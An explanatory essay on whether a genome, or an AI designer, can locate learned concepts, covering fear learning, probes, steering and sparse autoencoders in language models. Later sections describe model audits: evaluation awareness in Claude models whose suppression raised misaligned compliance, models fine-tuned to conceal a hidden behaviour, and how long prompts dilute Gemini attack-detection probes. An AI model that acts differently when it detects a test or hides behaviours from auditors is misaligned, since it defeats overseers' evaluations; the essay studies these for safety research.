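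Together the assessors turn a thought into a list of predictions, which Byrnes calls a scorecard. Innate circuits can use the scorecard because each entry always means the same thing. They combine it with information about the body, such as hunger or pain, to evaluate the thought as a whole. The brain tends to keep thoughts rated good and drop those rated bad. By default the steering subsystem accepts an assessor's forecast, but it can override the forecast when it has better information.

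As Asterisk explains, evolution could not use survival or reproduction as the training signal, because they come far too late to shape behaviour early in life. The steering subsystem that Byrnes describes instead sends many earlier and more specific signals, which differ between species.

Fear learning in the amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is the best-studied biological example of such a predictor. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before a mild shock to its feet. After a few pairings, it freezes at the tone alone. The shock causes distress without any learning, so it can serve as g. In 2010, Joshua Johansen, Joseph LeDoux and colleagues replaced the shock with light that directly activated neurons in the rats' lateral amygdala. Rats that heard the tone together with the light later froze at the tone, though they had never received a shock with it.

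The neurons that change when an animal learns to fear a tone do not seem to be fixed in advance. Sheena Josselyn's group estimated in 2007 that about 70% of neurons in the lateral amygdala receive signals about the tone, but only about a quarter change during learning. Neurons with more of the protein CREB at the time were more likely to be recruited. Animals can therefore learn the fear even though a fixed location for it would be wrong in most of them.

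Another experiment shows why it helps to separate predicting an outcome from judging it. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to induce a salt craving, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before tasting any salt again. On Byrnes's account, an assessor still predicted "salt", but an innate circuit judged that prediction differently because the body now needed salt. If the brain had stored only a single value for the lever, that value would have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again.

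The training signal can also come from another animal. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys edited videos of other monkeys reacting with fear to either toy snakes or flowers. The viewers came to fear the snakes but not the flowers. Innate biases evidently affect which cues a learner can associate with the signal.

An assessor can go wrong because it learns whatever predicts its signal. A laboratory rat comes to fear a harmless tone when an experimenter plays it before shocks. An assessor also cannot distinguish between thoughts that predict the signal equally well. The salivation assessor responds the same way to a menu and to a memory of a good meal, so strictly it detects "food is coming" rather than any particular idea. One reader of Byrnes's work asked how the scheme could produce a detector for deception, since no innate circuit recognises deception and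 could therefore supply g. Another reader agreed and suggested that evolution might have relied on concepts that are easier to signal, such as cooperation with anything that seems to be an agent.

A later review of Turner's essay objected that the genome already has access to many concepts that matter for survival. The reviewer argued that animals had circuits for handling hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had a cortex, and that the cortex learns to predict the signals it receives from those circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. As evidence, the reviewer noted that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that the older circuits deserved more attention, but asked whether anyone knew that they gave the genome access to abstract concepts. The example does not establish this, because a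 predictor trained on past frights would produce the same fear without any innate circuit that responds to the concept "armed stranger".

### Location relative to landmarks

Genes determine the rough positions of the first brain areas to receive signals from the senses. One reader suggested that, if the distances between concepts are also predictable, these areas could serve as landmarks for working out the positions of everything else. On a flat surface, a point's distances to three landmarks that are not on one line determine its position. The relative representations in the previous section relied on anchors whose positions were unknown until the network existed, but genes determine the rough positions of some anchors in advance.

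However, the argument conflates two kinds of distance. Relative representations measure how similar two patterns of activity are, whereas a genome must use distances in tissue to guide growing nerve fibres. Closely related ideas may not be represented near each other in the cortex.

There is still good evidence that landmarks narrow the search. In macaques, face patches form in cortex that already processes the centre of the visual field before the animals have learned much about faces. Zeynep Saygin, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections between each child's visual cortex and the rest of the brain at five predicted where the child's text area would be at eight. These predictions do better than a standard outline on the brain's surface, which Mitchell and colleagues found did not work for individual participants.

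But a narrowed search still leaves many candidates. Human cortex has roughly 80,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of its surface. If landmarks could fix a concept's position to within 5 millimetres, the remaining circle would contain about six million of the cortex's 16 billion neurons. Reducing the candidates by a factor of about 2,500 would help one of the other methods considerably, but landmarks alone could not locate the concept.

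Turner thought people born blind refute the landmark proposal. A circuit tied to the usual location would fail in them because their functional areas differ, yet they plainly care about others as much as anyone. He concluded that the circuit either does not exist or was never an important cause of caring.

A reader replied that a physical difference between brains need not change the algorithm they run, and that neuroscience understands too little to say whether it does. Later findings have made Turner's premise less secure. Marina Bedny and colleagues did find in 2011 that areas at the back of the brain that normally process vision respond to spoken sentences in people born blind. But that same year, Lior Reich, Amir Amedi and colleagues reported that reading Braille by touch activates nearly the same patch of the brain in people born blind as reading print does in sighted people. In 2020,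 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Kanwisher and colleagues had blind participants feel 3D-printed faces and other objects, and found a selective response to the faces in about the same place as the face area in sighted people. Blindness apparently changes the function of some regions greatly, while others keep their usual specialities.

Turner's inference also assumes that a circuit for caring has no backup. If genes supplied several routes, through voices, touch and faces, losing one might have little noticeable effect. Blindness makes it unlikely that people's concern for others depends only on a fixed visual location, but it does not count against proxy matching or thought assessors, which can learn from whichever senses remain.

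### What the genome still has to fix

These proposals change what the genome has to choose before learning. Let F be a procedure that takes a brain's own activity and the signals from its innate circuits and produces a readout, written F(s) for the brain that s produces. The best a genome can then achieve is

max_F Eₛ[ A(F(s), s) ].

If F ignores experience and always returns the same w, it performs the same as a fixed readout. If its training signals match the concept perfectly and experience is plentiful, it performs nearly as well as an engineer who fits a readout to each finished network. Before learning begins, the genome fixes only the learning procedure, the signals that train it and the period in which learning is possible. Each brain then fits its own readout.

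Whether this counts as the genome accessing a concept depends partly on what "accessing" means. Richard Ngo, whose conversation with Turner had raised Turner's estimate to 8%, complained that one person might call a method roundabout while another calls it direct specification. Turner's claim denies only direct wiring, so an assessor trained from scratch does not violate it. Another reader thought the first and third claims of the trilemma were both partly true, which seems right if the innate signals are reusable and the detectors are not. A third reader suggested a test that ignores mechanism, which is to look for a gene whose only observable effect is to change how its carriers think about, say, seeking power. Finding such a gene would show that the genome can finely control a concept, however indirectly, though isolating a single effect would be hard.

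The innate part could be fairly small. A comment under *The heritability of human values*, an essay criticising Turner and Quintin Pope's theory of human values, estimates that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes or wants. These are guesses, but they are consistent with a genome that specifies how to learn and leaves most of the content to experience.

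The main remaining restriction is that a genome can train a readout only on events that some innate circuit already recognises, so a concept such as deception may never get a training signal. The genome also cannot check what the readout learned, so a gosling that imprints on a person is not corrected.

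## Finding a concept in a model that has already been trained

Unlike the genome, a designer who waits until training is over can choose the examples used to fit a readout, record every activation and discard the readout if it fails a test. The designer usually collects labelled examples, records the model's activations on them, chooses a layer, fits a probe and tests it on new examples. The designer then adds or removes the concept direction in the activations to test whether the model uses it.

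### Fitting a probe

Ali Jalal-Kamali followed this procedure in *From Behavior to Mechanism* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta with 80 layers. The test used 100 requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as drafting a message with an unkind slant. Llama sidestepped 42 of them by asking for clarification and gave substantive answers to the other 58. Jalal-Kamali wanted to know whether the activations just before the first word of a response already showed whether Llama would sidestep the request or answer it.

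Five other language models classified each response, and the most common answer became its label. Jalal-Kamali then recorded Llama's 8,192 activations at the end of each prompt in every fourth layer, and fitted a separate probe to each of those layers. On held-out prompts, with both kinds of response weighted equally so that guessing scores 0.5, accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The highest of the 20 scores is probably slightly inflated by chance, so the similar scores from layer 36 to layer 76 are better evidence than the highest score alone.

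Some of that accuracy came from the prompts. The same kind of probe scored 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses. Requests that lead to a clarifying question tend to be ambiguous, and even a small model can detect ambiguity. The small model was therefore enough to achieve about 60% of the large model's margin over guessing. The rest may reflect the response the large model was about to give, or the large model may just represent the prompt in more detail.

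Testing a probe on held-out examples cannot reveal a flaw shared by the whole collection. Suppose every fraud message in a collection is an email and every harmless one is a chat message. Suppose also that, in the 4,096-dimension example, the email format shifts activations by 4 standard deviations, as much as fraud does, along a direction at right angles to the fraud direction. A probe built by subtracting averages will point halfway between the two directions. With unlimited examples, it scores an AUROC above 0.9999 on held-out messages from the same collection. The same probe scores 0.86 on messages where half of each kind are emails, and does no better than guessing where the fraud messages are chats and the harmless ones are emails.

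Designers therefore also need test data gathered in a different way. Google researchers, for instance, found that their Gemini probes generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes a broader check on concept vectors. It ranks real chat exchanges and web text by how closely their activations align with a vector in the middle third of a model's layers, then keeps the 128 texts at each end of the ranking. Another language model judges these texts. If the top texts for "fraud" are mostly invoices, the vector represents something other than fraud.

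### Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can detect information that has no influence on what the model does. To test for influence, Jalal-Kamali took the difference of averages at layer 40 from one half of the collection and scaled it to length 1, giving a direction v that points toward clarifying questions. While Llama responded to the other 50 prompts, Jalal-Kamali added αv to the activations at layer 40, where α sets the size and sign of the change.

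| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The largest pushes were about as long as a typical activation vector at that layer (length 12.1), so they were severe, but the responses stayed fluent.

Removing the direction is the complementary test. At every layer, the experiment replaced the activations h with

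h − (h · v)v,

which leaves nothing along v for later layers to read. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 prompts to 9. When the two halves of the collection swapped roles, they fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction altered the wording of most responses but left the counts at 19 and 23. The direction evidently carries most of this behaviour, though a few clarifying questions survived its removal.

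But a random direction is a weak comparison. In 8,192 dimensions it lies almost at right angles to anything the model computes with, so a direction built from almost any real difference between prompts might outperform it, even one for the wrong concept. *SteerCheck* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It matches directions by how much they change the model's word predictions instead of by length, and compares the candidate with others built in the same way. Those others may be partly aligned with the candidate, so auditors have to report how closely. In one open-ended test calibrated against human judgements, a DeepSeek model passed and a Qwen model did not, while the automatic judge failed its own calibration.

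The location that a probe finds is also less definite than it looks, because with 50 examples, quite different directions can detect a concept almost equally well. Jalal-Kamali fitted a second direction with a more elaborate formula, and it separated held-out prompts about as well as the difference of averages. The AUROCs on the two halves were 0.96 and 0.91 for the elaborate formula, and 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference of averages. But the elaborate directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29 with each other, compared with 0.82 for the simpler ones.

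### Searching without naming the concept first

A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders work the other way round. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at any time:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Here h is the list of activations and z is a much longer list of features. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights, and σ sets most of z to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest entries. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. Each feature's direction is a column of W₂. Because the autoencoder has to reconstruct every input from a small number of features, researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept.

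Researchers, or more often a language model, must still work out what each feature means by reading the texts on which it is active, then write a short label for it. The labels now come after the search instead of before it, so a person may recognise a concept in the texts that they would never have thought to look for.

An autoencoder also starts from random weights, so this method involves two seeds. Changing the language model's seed changes where the model represents the concepts, which is the variation Turner's argument relies on. If only the autoencoder's seed changes, the autoencoder divides the activations into features differently, but the language model and its activations stay the same.

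Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how a sparse autoencoder's random seed affects the features it learns. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights, and matched each feature in one with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder weights both gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across two seeds. The share was 42% for a smaller autoencoder on Pythia 160M, and with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in any one run still appeared in no other run.

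Feature overlap between runs fell as autoencoders grew and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared features had sensible labels, so each run had evidently missed concepts that another run found. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of features is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

Google DeepMind started every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. One group used that collection to match features across neighbouring layers, and the group's success probably depended on the shared seed.

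In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that differ between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Overlap was much higher than on Llama 3 8B, but GPT-2 is a far smaller model and its autoencoders had an eighth as many features. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap was higher for smaller models and for autoencoders with fewer features.

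Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, against 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

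The unstable features were also less arbitrary than they seemed, because the region of activation space they covered reappeared even though the individual features rarely did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

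Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They prove that if activations are sums of a few basic features, larger autoencoders should recover more of those features, starting with the most common. In tests on two large models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,096 had matches in every larger one up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while the directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, mostly had no overlap. These results fit the theory, but it remains unproven that activations are sums of a few basic features.

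The autoencoder's seed matters less to a designer than one might think from the 30% figure. A feature that an autoencoder has found is a fixed direction in one particular model, and the designer can test it on new texts and by steering, whichever seed produced it. Negative findings are weaker, because if one autoencoder has no feature for deception, another might. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling features from several runs and building a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

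### Located concepts in audits

AI companies now use these methods to check models before release. Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each of its Claude models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first of these reports to use tools that examine a model's internal workings. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described sparse autoencoder features as one of several practical tools for its alignment assessment.

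Anthropic's auditors looked in Opus 4.6 for the concept of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that somebody is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing that test doesn't show how it behaves otherwise. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the results of suppressing the model's internal representations of this concept. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions from operators and with misuse, while other evaluations changed little.

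Anthropic gave two explanations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggested. Or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in deployment. Thezvi remarked that the second explanation should not be so hard to check. Either way, the auditors learned something they could not have learned from the model's behaviour alone.

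Later audits found the same concept in other models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

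Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because readers can learn from a count of transcripts how often the concept matters, but not whether the test results make the model look safer than it is.

Auditors of a trained model have no known answer to check their findings against. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues created known answers by fine-tuning each model to have a hidden behaviour that it will not admit to, then having an AI agent try to uncover it. One of the agent's tools steers the model with an honesty direction, which is the difference between the model's activations when it is prompted to be honest and when it is prompted to deceive. The researchers had to compute this direction separately for every model, because the same prompts produce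 different activation differences when the weights differ.

The original honesty tool did not help. On two sets of models built from Llama-3.3-70B, agents without steering discovered 42–44% of the hidden behaviours, and agents with the tool discovered 35–39%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83–91% for a new honesty direction, built from different contrasting examples and applied differently. The people who made the new tool also ran the comparison, and deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to expose than ones that arise in ordinary training. But the gap between two directions both called "honesty" shows how much the result depends on the examples.

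### Turner's premise after four years

If locating a trained network's "tree" concept means detecting when trees come up, it is no longer hard, contrary to Turner's premise in *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Two hundred labelled texts and a subtraction would probably produce a decent detector in any current open model. One hundred examples were enough to find a direction for Llama's tendency to ask for clarification, which is a more obscure target than trees.

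Turner's tree-counting designer needed more than a readout that responds whenever trees come up, since that would also respond to a poem about a forest or a plan to cut one down. Fitting a probe for the number of trees would require cases in which people know what the model believes about that number, and none of the experiments above attempts anything like this. Turner's premise has failed for topics and for some tendencies, but these experiments leave it more or less untested for a quantity in the model's picture of the world.

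### What inspection does not supply

The first difficulty is getting reliable labels. Jalal-Kamali relied on agreement between models partly because human raters would not have settled which labels were correct. In an earlier study, people making comparable judgements agreed with one another at only 0.49 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judges agreed closely on broad distinctions, such as whether a response resisted an instruction (0.90), but much less on which of three similar kinds of compliance a response showed (0.41).

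The labels also depended on the information the judges were given. The judges reproduced 96.3% of their labels when they repeated the task with identical prompts, but 86.6% when Jalal-Kamali removed the note explaining what each item was meant to test. A misunderstanding shared by all the judges would shift the probe toward the wrong concept.

Some concepts are harder still because the correct label depends on facts inside the model. A person can label a message as fraudulent by investigating it, but often can't tell whether a model that said something false was lying or mistaken. AuditBench avoids this problem for its honesty direction by instructing the model to deceive, which makes the label certain. The method assumes that the model uses the same representation when it deceives without instructions. A very capable model may also have concepts that no person has. An autoencoder might isolate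 one of them, but people would still have to make sense of the texts that activate it.

Even with good labels, the model's concept may differ from the designer's. One example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), the auditors studied the model's misbehaviour with emotion vectors, autoencoder features and tools that put activations into words. Peiris argues that the published results fit two hypotheses. The vectors might track states that work like emotions, or the kind of situation the model is in. Reporting the emotion vectors and autoencoder features together for the most serious episodes would help to separate the two, but the card does not do this. If the vectors track situations, a designer who penalised a "desperation" vector might only be penalising difficult situations.

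A plausible label also does not prove that the model has the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and an automatic labelling system still produced explanations that scored well. The random model was identifiable because few of its features reappeared when the autoencoder's seed changed. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence of a concept than a convincing label.

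Failing to find a concept in a trained model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The designer may have looked in the wrong layer, used too few examples, or assumed that the model represents the concept as a straight direction when the representation is more complicated. A steering test that has no effect is also weak evidence, because a model may represent a concept in several places and steering at one layer may not affect them all.

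### Labels compared with innate detectors

A designer's labelled examples play the same role as the innate detectors in Cannell's proxy matching, and consistent errors in them cause errors in the probe in the same way. But the designer can choose examples much more freely, including examples of tax fraud or sarcasm. If the probe confuses fraud with email, the designer can add harmless emails and fit it again. The designer can also check the probe by steering, which involves changing the model's activations, observing the effect, and then restoring them.

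The genome has one advantage over a model's designer. Its signals for hunger and pain come from the animal's own body, so they are accurate about the animal's state, and they keep arriving throughout life in the situations the animal actually meets. A designer has no signal as dependable for a model's honesty or intentions, and has to build artificial cases and hope they resemble the real ones.

A designer who can record a finished model's activations can find where a concept is represented, which the genome cannot do in a brain. The designer has to repeat this work for each new model, and outsiders can't do any of it when the developer keeps the weights private. The designer also still needs a teaching signal to identify the concept. Supplying one takes modest effort for concepts that people can recognise in examples, such as trees or fraud, so the designer is not in the genome's position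 there. For deception, the designer still depends on a proxy, much as the genome does, but has better ways of finding out when the proxy is wrong.

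## Using one readout on many copies with the same weights

Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so a readout fitted once works on all of them. In the 4,096-dimension example, a readout fitted on 1,000 labelled examples, half of them positive, has an AUROC of about 0.98. If a person takes a minute to label each example, the labelling takes about 17 hours, or 0.06 seconds per copy when divided among a million copies.

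A neuroscientist who wanted the same readout in a million people could reuse the labels but not the recordings. Each person would have to read all 1,000 messages while equipment recorded the relevant neurons. At ten seconds a message, that would take nearly three hours per person and 2.8 million hours in total, even if equipment existed that could do it safely. Evolution avoids the need for such recordings by having each brain fit its own readouts, which is why every gosling has to learn what its parent looks like.

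A shared readout also takes little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and only the probe's arithmetic is extra. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every message, with comparable accuracy.

### Mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton describes this difference between brains and AI systems as one between mortal and immortal computation. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but physically different machines can run exactly the same model. The model is "immortal" because it outlasts any machine that runs it. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. But whatever it learned would depend on those quirks and would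 be lost when the hardware failed, which makes the computation "mortal".

A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger one imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Thousands of digital copies can share what they learn much faster, by each training on different data and then averaging their weight changes. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. If one copy's data push weight 17 up by 0.02 and another's push it up by 0.04, raising it by 0.03 in both is a sensible compromise. In two networks trained from different seeds, weight 17 does unrelated jobs, so the average would be meaningless. A shared readout relies on the same correspondence between copies, because each of its entries refers to a particular place in the network.

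Training a student to copy its teacher's outputs would not preserve a readout, because the student can represent the same concept elsewhere, as the ten image classifiers did despite their nearly equal accuracy. If developers moved to mortal hardware, they would have to fit a new readout to every chip. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AI with general, human-like abilities may need such hardware, partly because it could save energy. Hinton thinks large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge. Developers' ability to reuse one readout on many copies therefore depends on their continuing to use digital hardware. That could change, though nothing suggests that it soon will.

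### Genetically identical animals

The closest thing in biology to copies of a model is a set of genetically identical animals. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, used electron microscopy to map every connection in the brains of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms. If genes could copy a finished brain, this would be an easy case, because the worm's brain has only about 200 cells and the animals grew up in the same conditions.

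The shape and position of the nerve fibres were much the same in every worm, but about 43% of the connections between cells, containing 16% of the synapses, were not conserved from one animal to the next. These variable connections were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in adults, compared with 6.6 for the stable ones. Connections from motor neurons varied least, and those from neurons that release modulating chemicals varied most.

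Only two of the eight worms were adults, so the researchers had to separate differences between individuals from changes with age. They put connections that changed consistently as the worms grew in one class and connections that followed no pattern in another. The worm's genome comes closer than any other animal's to overcoming the constraint on addresses, because the worm's cells sit in predictable places. Even so, it does not produce two identical sets of connections.

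In fruit flies, such differences can affect behaviour. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, watched flies walk back and forth between two black stripes they could not reach. Some flies walked a narrow path and others wandered, and each fly kept its own style when retested days later. Strains inbred for 20 generations, which had little genetic variety left, were no less varied in their behaviour. Breeding from the flies with the narrowest or widest paths did not change how their offspring walked.

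The researchers traced the variation to visual neurons that cross from one side of the brain to the other. In an early analysis of 103 flies, the number of these neurons ranged from 22 to 68, and their wiring often differed between the left and right halves of one brain, even though both halves have the same genes. Flies with more lopsided wiring took narrower paths (a correlation of −0.67). When the researchers silenced the neurons, the correlation vanished. Chance during development had given each fly a slightly different circuit, which it kept for life.

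### Identical twins

TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, a plain-language summary of the fly research, suggests that the differences between identical twins raised together might also illustrate the importance of chance. Scans of twins can't isolate chance, but they show how far two brains with the same genes are from being copies of each other.

Ribeiro, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, used scans of 380 twins, who were each scanned on two different days. For each scan, they calculated how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of 268 brain regions. They then compared each scan with everyone's scans from the other day to find the closest match.

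| Whose scan the researchers were looking for | How often it was the closest match |
|---|---|
| The same person's | 97.8% |
| An identical twin's | 57.2% |
| A fraternal twin's | 8.9% |

The researchers left each person's own scans out of the twin searches. When they shuffled the twin pairings at random, the success rate never exceeded 1.6%, so identical twins' brains are unusually alike. But a person's own scan from another day almost always matched better than their twin's. These scans measure activity that rises and falls together, which is only an indirect sign of physical wiring.

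Abbasi, Duncan and Rajimehr (2020), in *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas*, found that maps of the brain's response to faces, bodies and places were more alike in 134 pairs of identical twins than in 78 pairs of fraternal twins. Even where genes had a statistically significant effect, they accounted for only about 25% of the variation between people. The other 75% includes scanner error as well as experience and chance, so the true genetic share could be larger. *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants* reports a similar pattern for two face areas in 121 identical and 75 fraternal pairs. Both studies drew on the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

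Identical twins are like two training runs with the same code and different seeds. They share the instructions for building a learner, while copies of a model also share the weights that training produced. A readout fitted to one twin's brain would have to be refitted for the other, and the same would be true of clones or inbred animals.

### The same weights in a different context

A readout that works the same way on every copy of a model can still be wrong. The copies also receive very different inputs. One may answer a one-line question while another reads a million tokens of code.

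Google DeepMind researchers met this problem when they built probes for Gemini to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones made by placing a harmful request at the start, end or near the end of a large body of code. Harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates for five of the probes.

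| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all token scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Sum of the highest token scores, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

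The failure of the averaging probe is mostly arithmetic. If a harmful request takes up k of a prompt's n tokens, with an average score of a against b for the rest, the prompt's score is

b + (k/n)(a − b).

When the prompt contains only the request, k/n is 1. When a 500-token request sits inside 900,000 tokens of code, k/n is 1/1,800 and the signal nearly disappears. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to set off the alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance of containing at least one.

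The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments averages over short windows and takes the highest average. It kept both errors low without any long training prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. Either fix has to be paid for only once, since the repaired probe works on every copy. The estimate of 1,000 examples is too low for a monitor that has to work in many settings, but even ten times that number would cost very little per copy.

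Copies also differ in the kind of work they do. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six open models in ordinary chat and again as agents, which use tools to work through a task in several steps. For each model, Pinto estimated the steering strength that produced half of the maximum effect. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B needed 62% of the strength it needed in chat, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 121%. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B needed 36%. The estimated maximum effect hardly changed between the two settings, so the same direction still worked, but at a different strength.

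Pinto worked alone, set aside two of eight comparisons that failed a validity check, and found on review that a score meant to correct for response length still varied with length. The experiments also tested steering, not readouts. Still, the result suggests that a readout might need a new threshold in each setting even when its direction still works.

In the worked example, a perfectly fitted readout catches 95% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate. If agent work raised the scores for harmful and harmless cases alike by one standard deviation, with the threshold unchanged, the AUROC would stay at 0.998 but the false-positive rate would rise to 9%. If agent work lowered them by the same amount, there would be almost no false alarms, but the readout would catch only 75% of positives. The designer could correct either error by resetting the threshold on ordinary agent traffic, nearly all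 of which is harmless, without labelling any new attacks.

### The same weights on different machines

The Korean OhmyNews commentary *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects to Hinton's claim that copies do "exactly" the same thing. Copies with bit-for-bit identical stored weights can still produce different results, because chips round numbers differently and because driver versions and the scheduling of parallel operations affect the calculations. The commentary offers no measurements, but these differences do occur.

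In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token, but still received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and eight another. The researchers attributed the differences to the way servers process requests in groups. The size of the group changes the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When they rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical.

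Differences this small would rarely affect a readout. If rounding moves a score by 0.01 standard deviations, which is probably an overestimate, only about one harmless input in 1,900 in the worked example lies that close to the threshold. The effect is larger when two copies choose different words. They then process different inputs, so a readout should give them different scores, and it remains just as accurate on both.

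Faults in the serving software can do more damage. Also in September 2025, Anthropic described three that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another, on Google's chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, which involved the compiler that turns a program into instructions for a chip, could drop the most likely next token from the model's shortlist.

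The model chooses from that shortlist after it has computed its activations, so a readout of a middle layer would have worked as usual while the answers got worse. But a fault in the layers themselves could distort the readout's scores on only one type of chip. The sensible precaution is to run the same few hundred test inputs on each platform and compare the readout's scores, which takes far less work than fitting a separate readout for each. Compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, is a bigger change and produces a new network.

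### Copies that go on learning

Some providers let business customers fine-tune a private version of a model, and anyone can fine-tune an open one. A provider with 500 such customers has 500 different networks to monitor. Each version starts from the original model's weights, so a readout fitted to the original may still work, depending on how much the fine-tuning changed. It is unclear how much of the AI in use in late 2026 runs on customer-specific weights.

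One readout would be harder to use on copies that kept learning from their own users, because their weights would diverge. The OhmyNews commentary points out that today's large language models don't learn this way. Developers train them mainly between releases, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is usually reading stored text from earlier conversations. This makes its inputs more varied but leaves its weights unchanged, so the readout is still applied to the same network.

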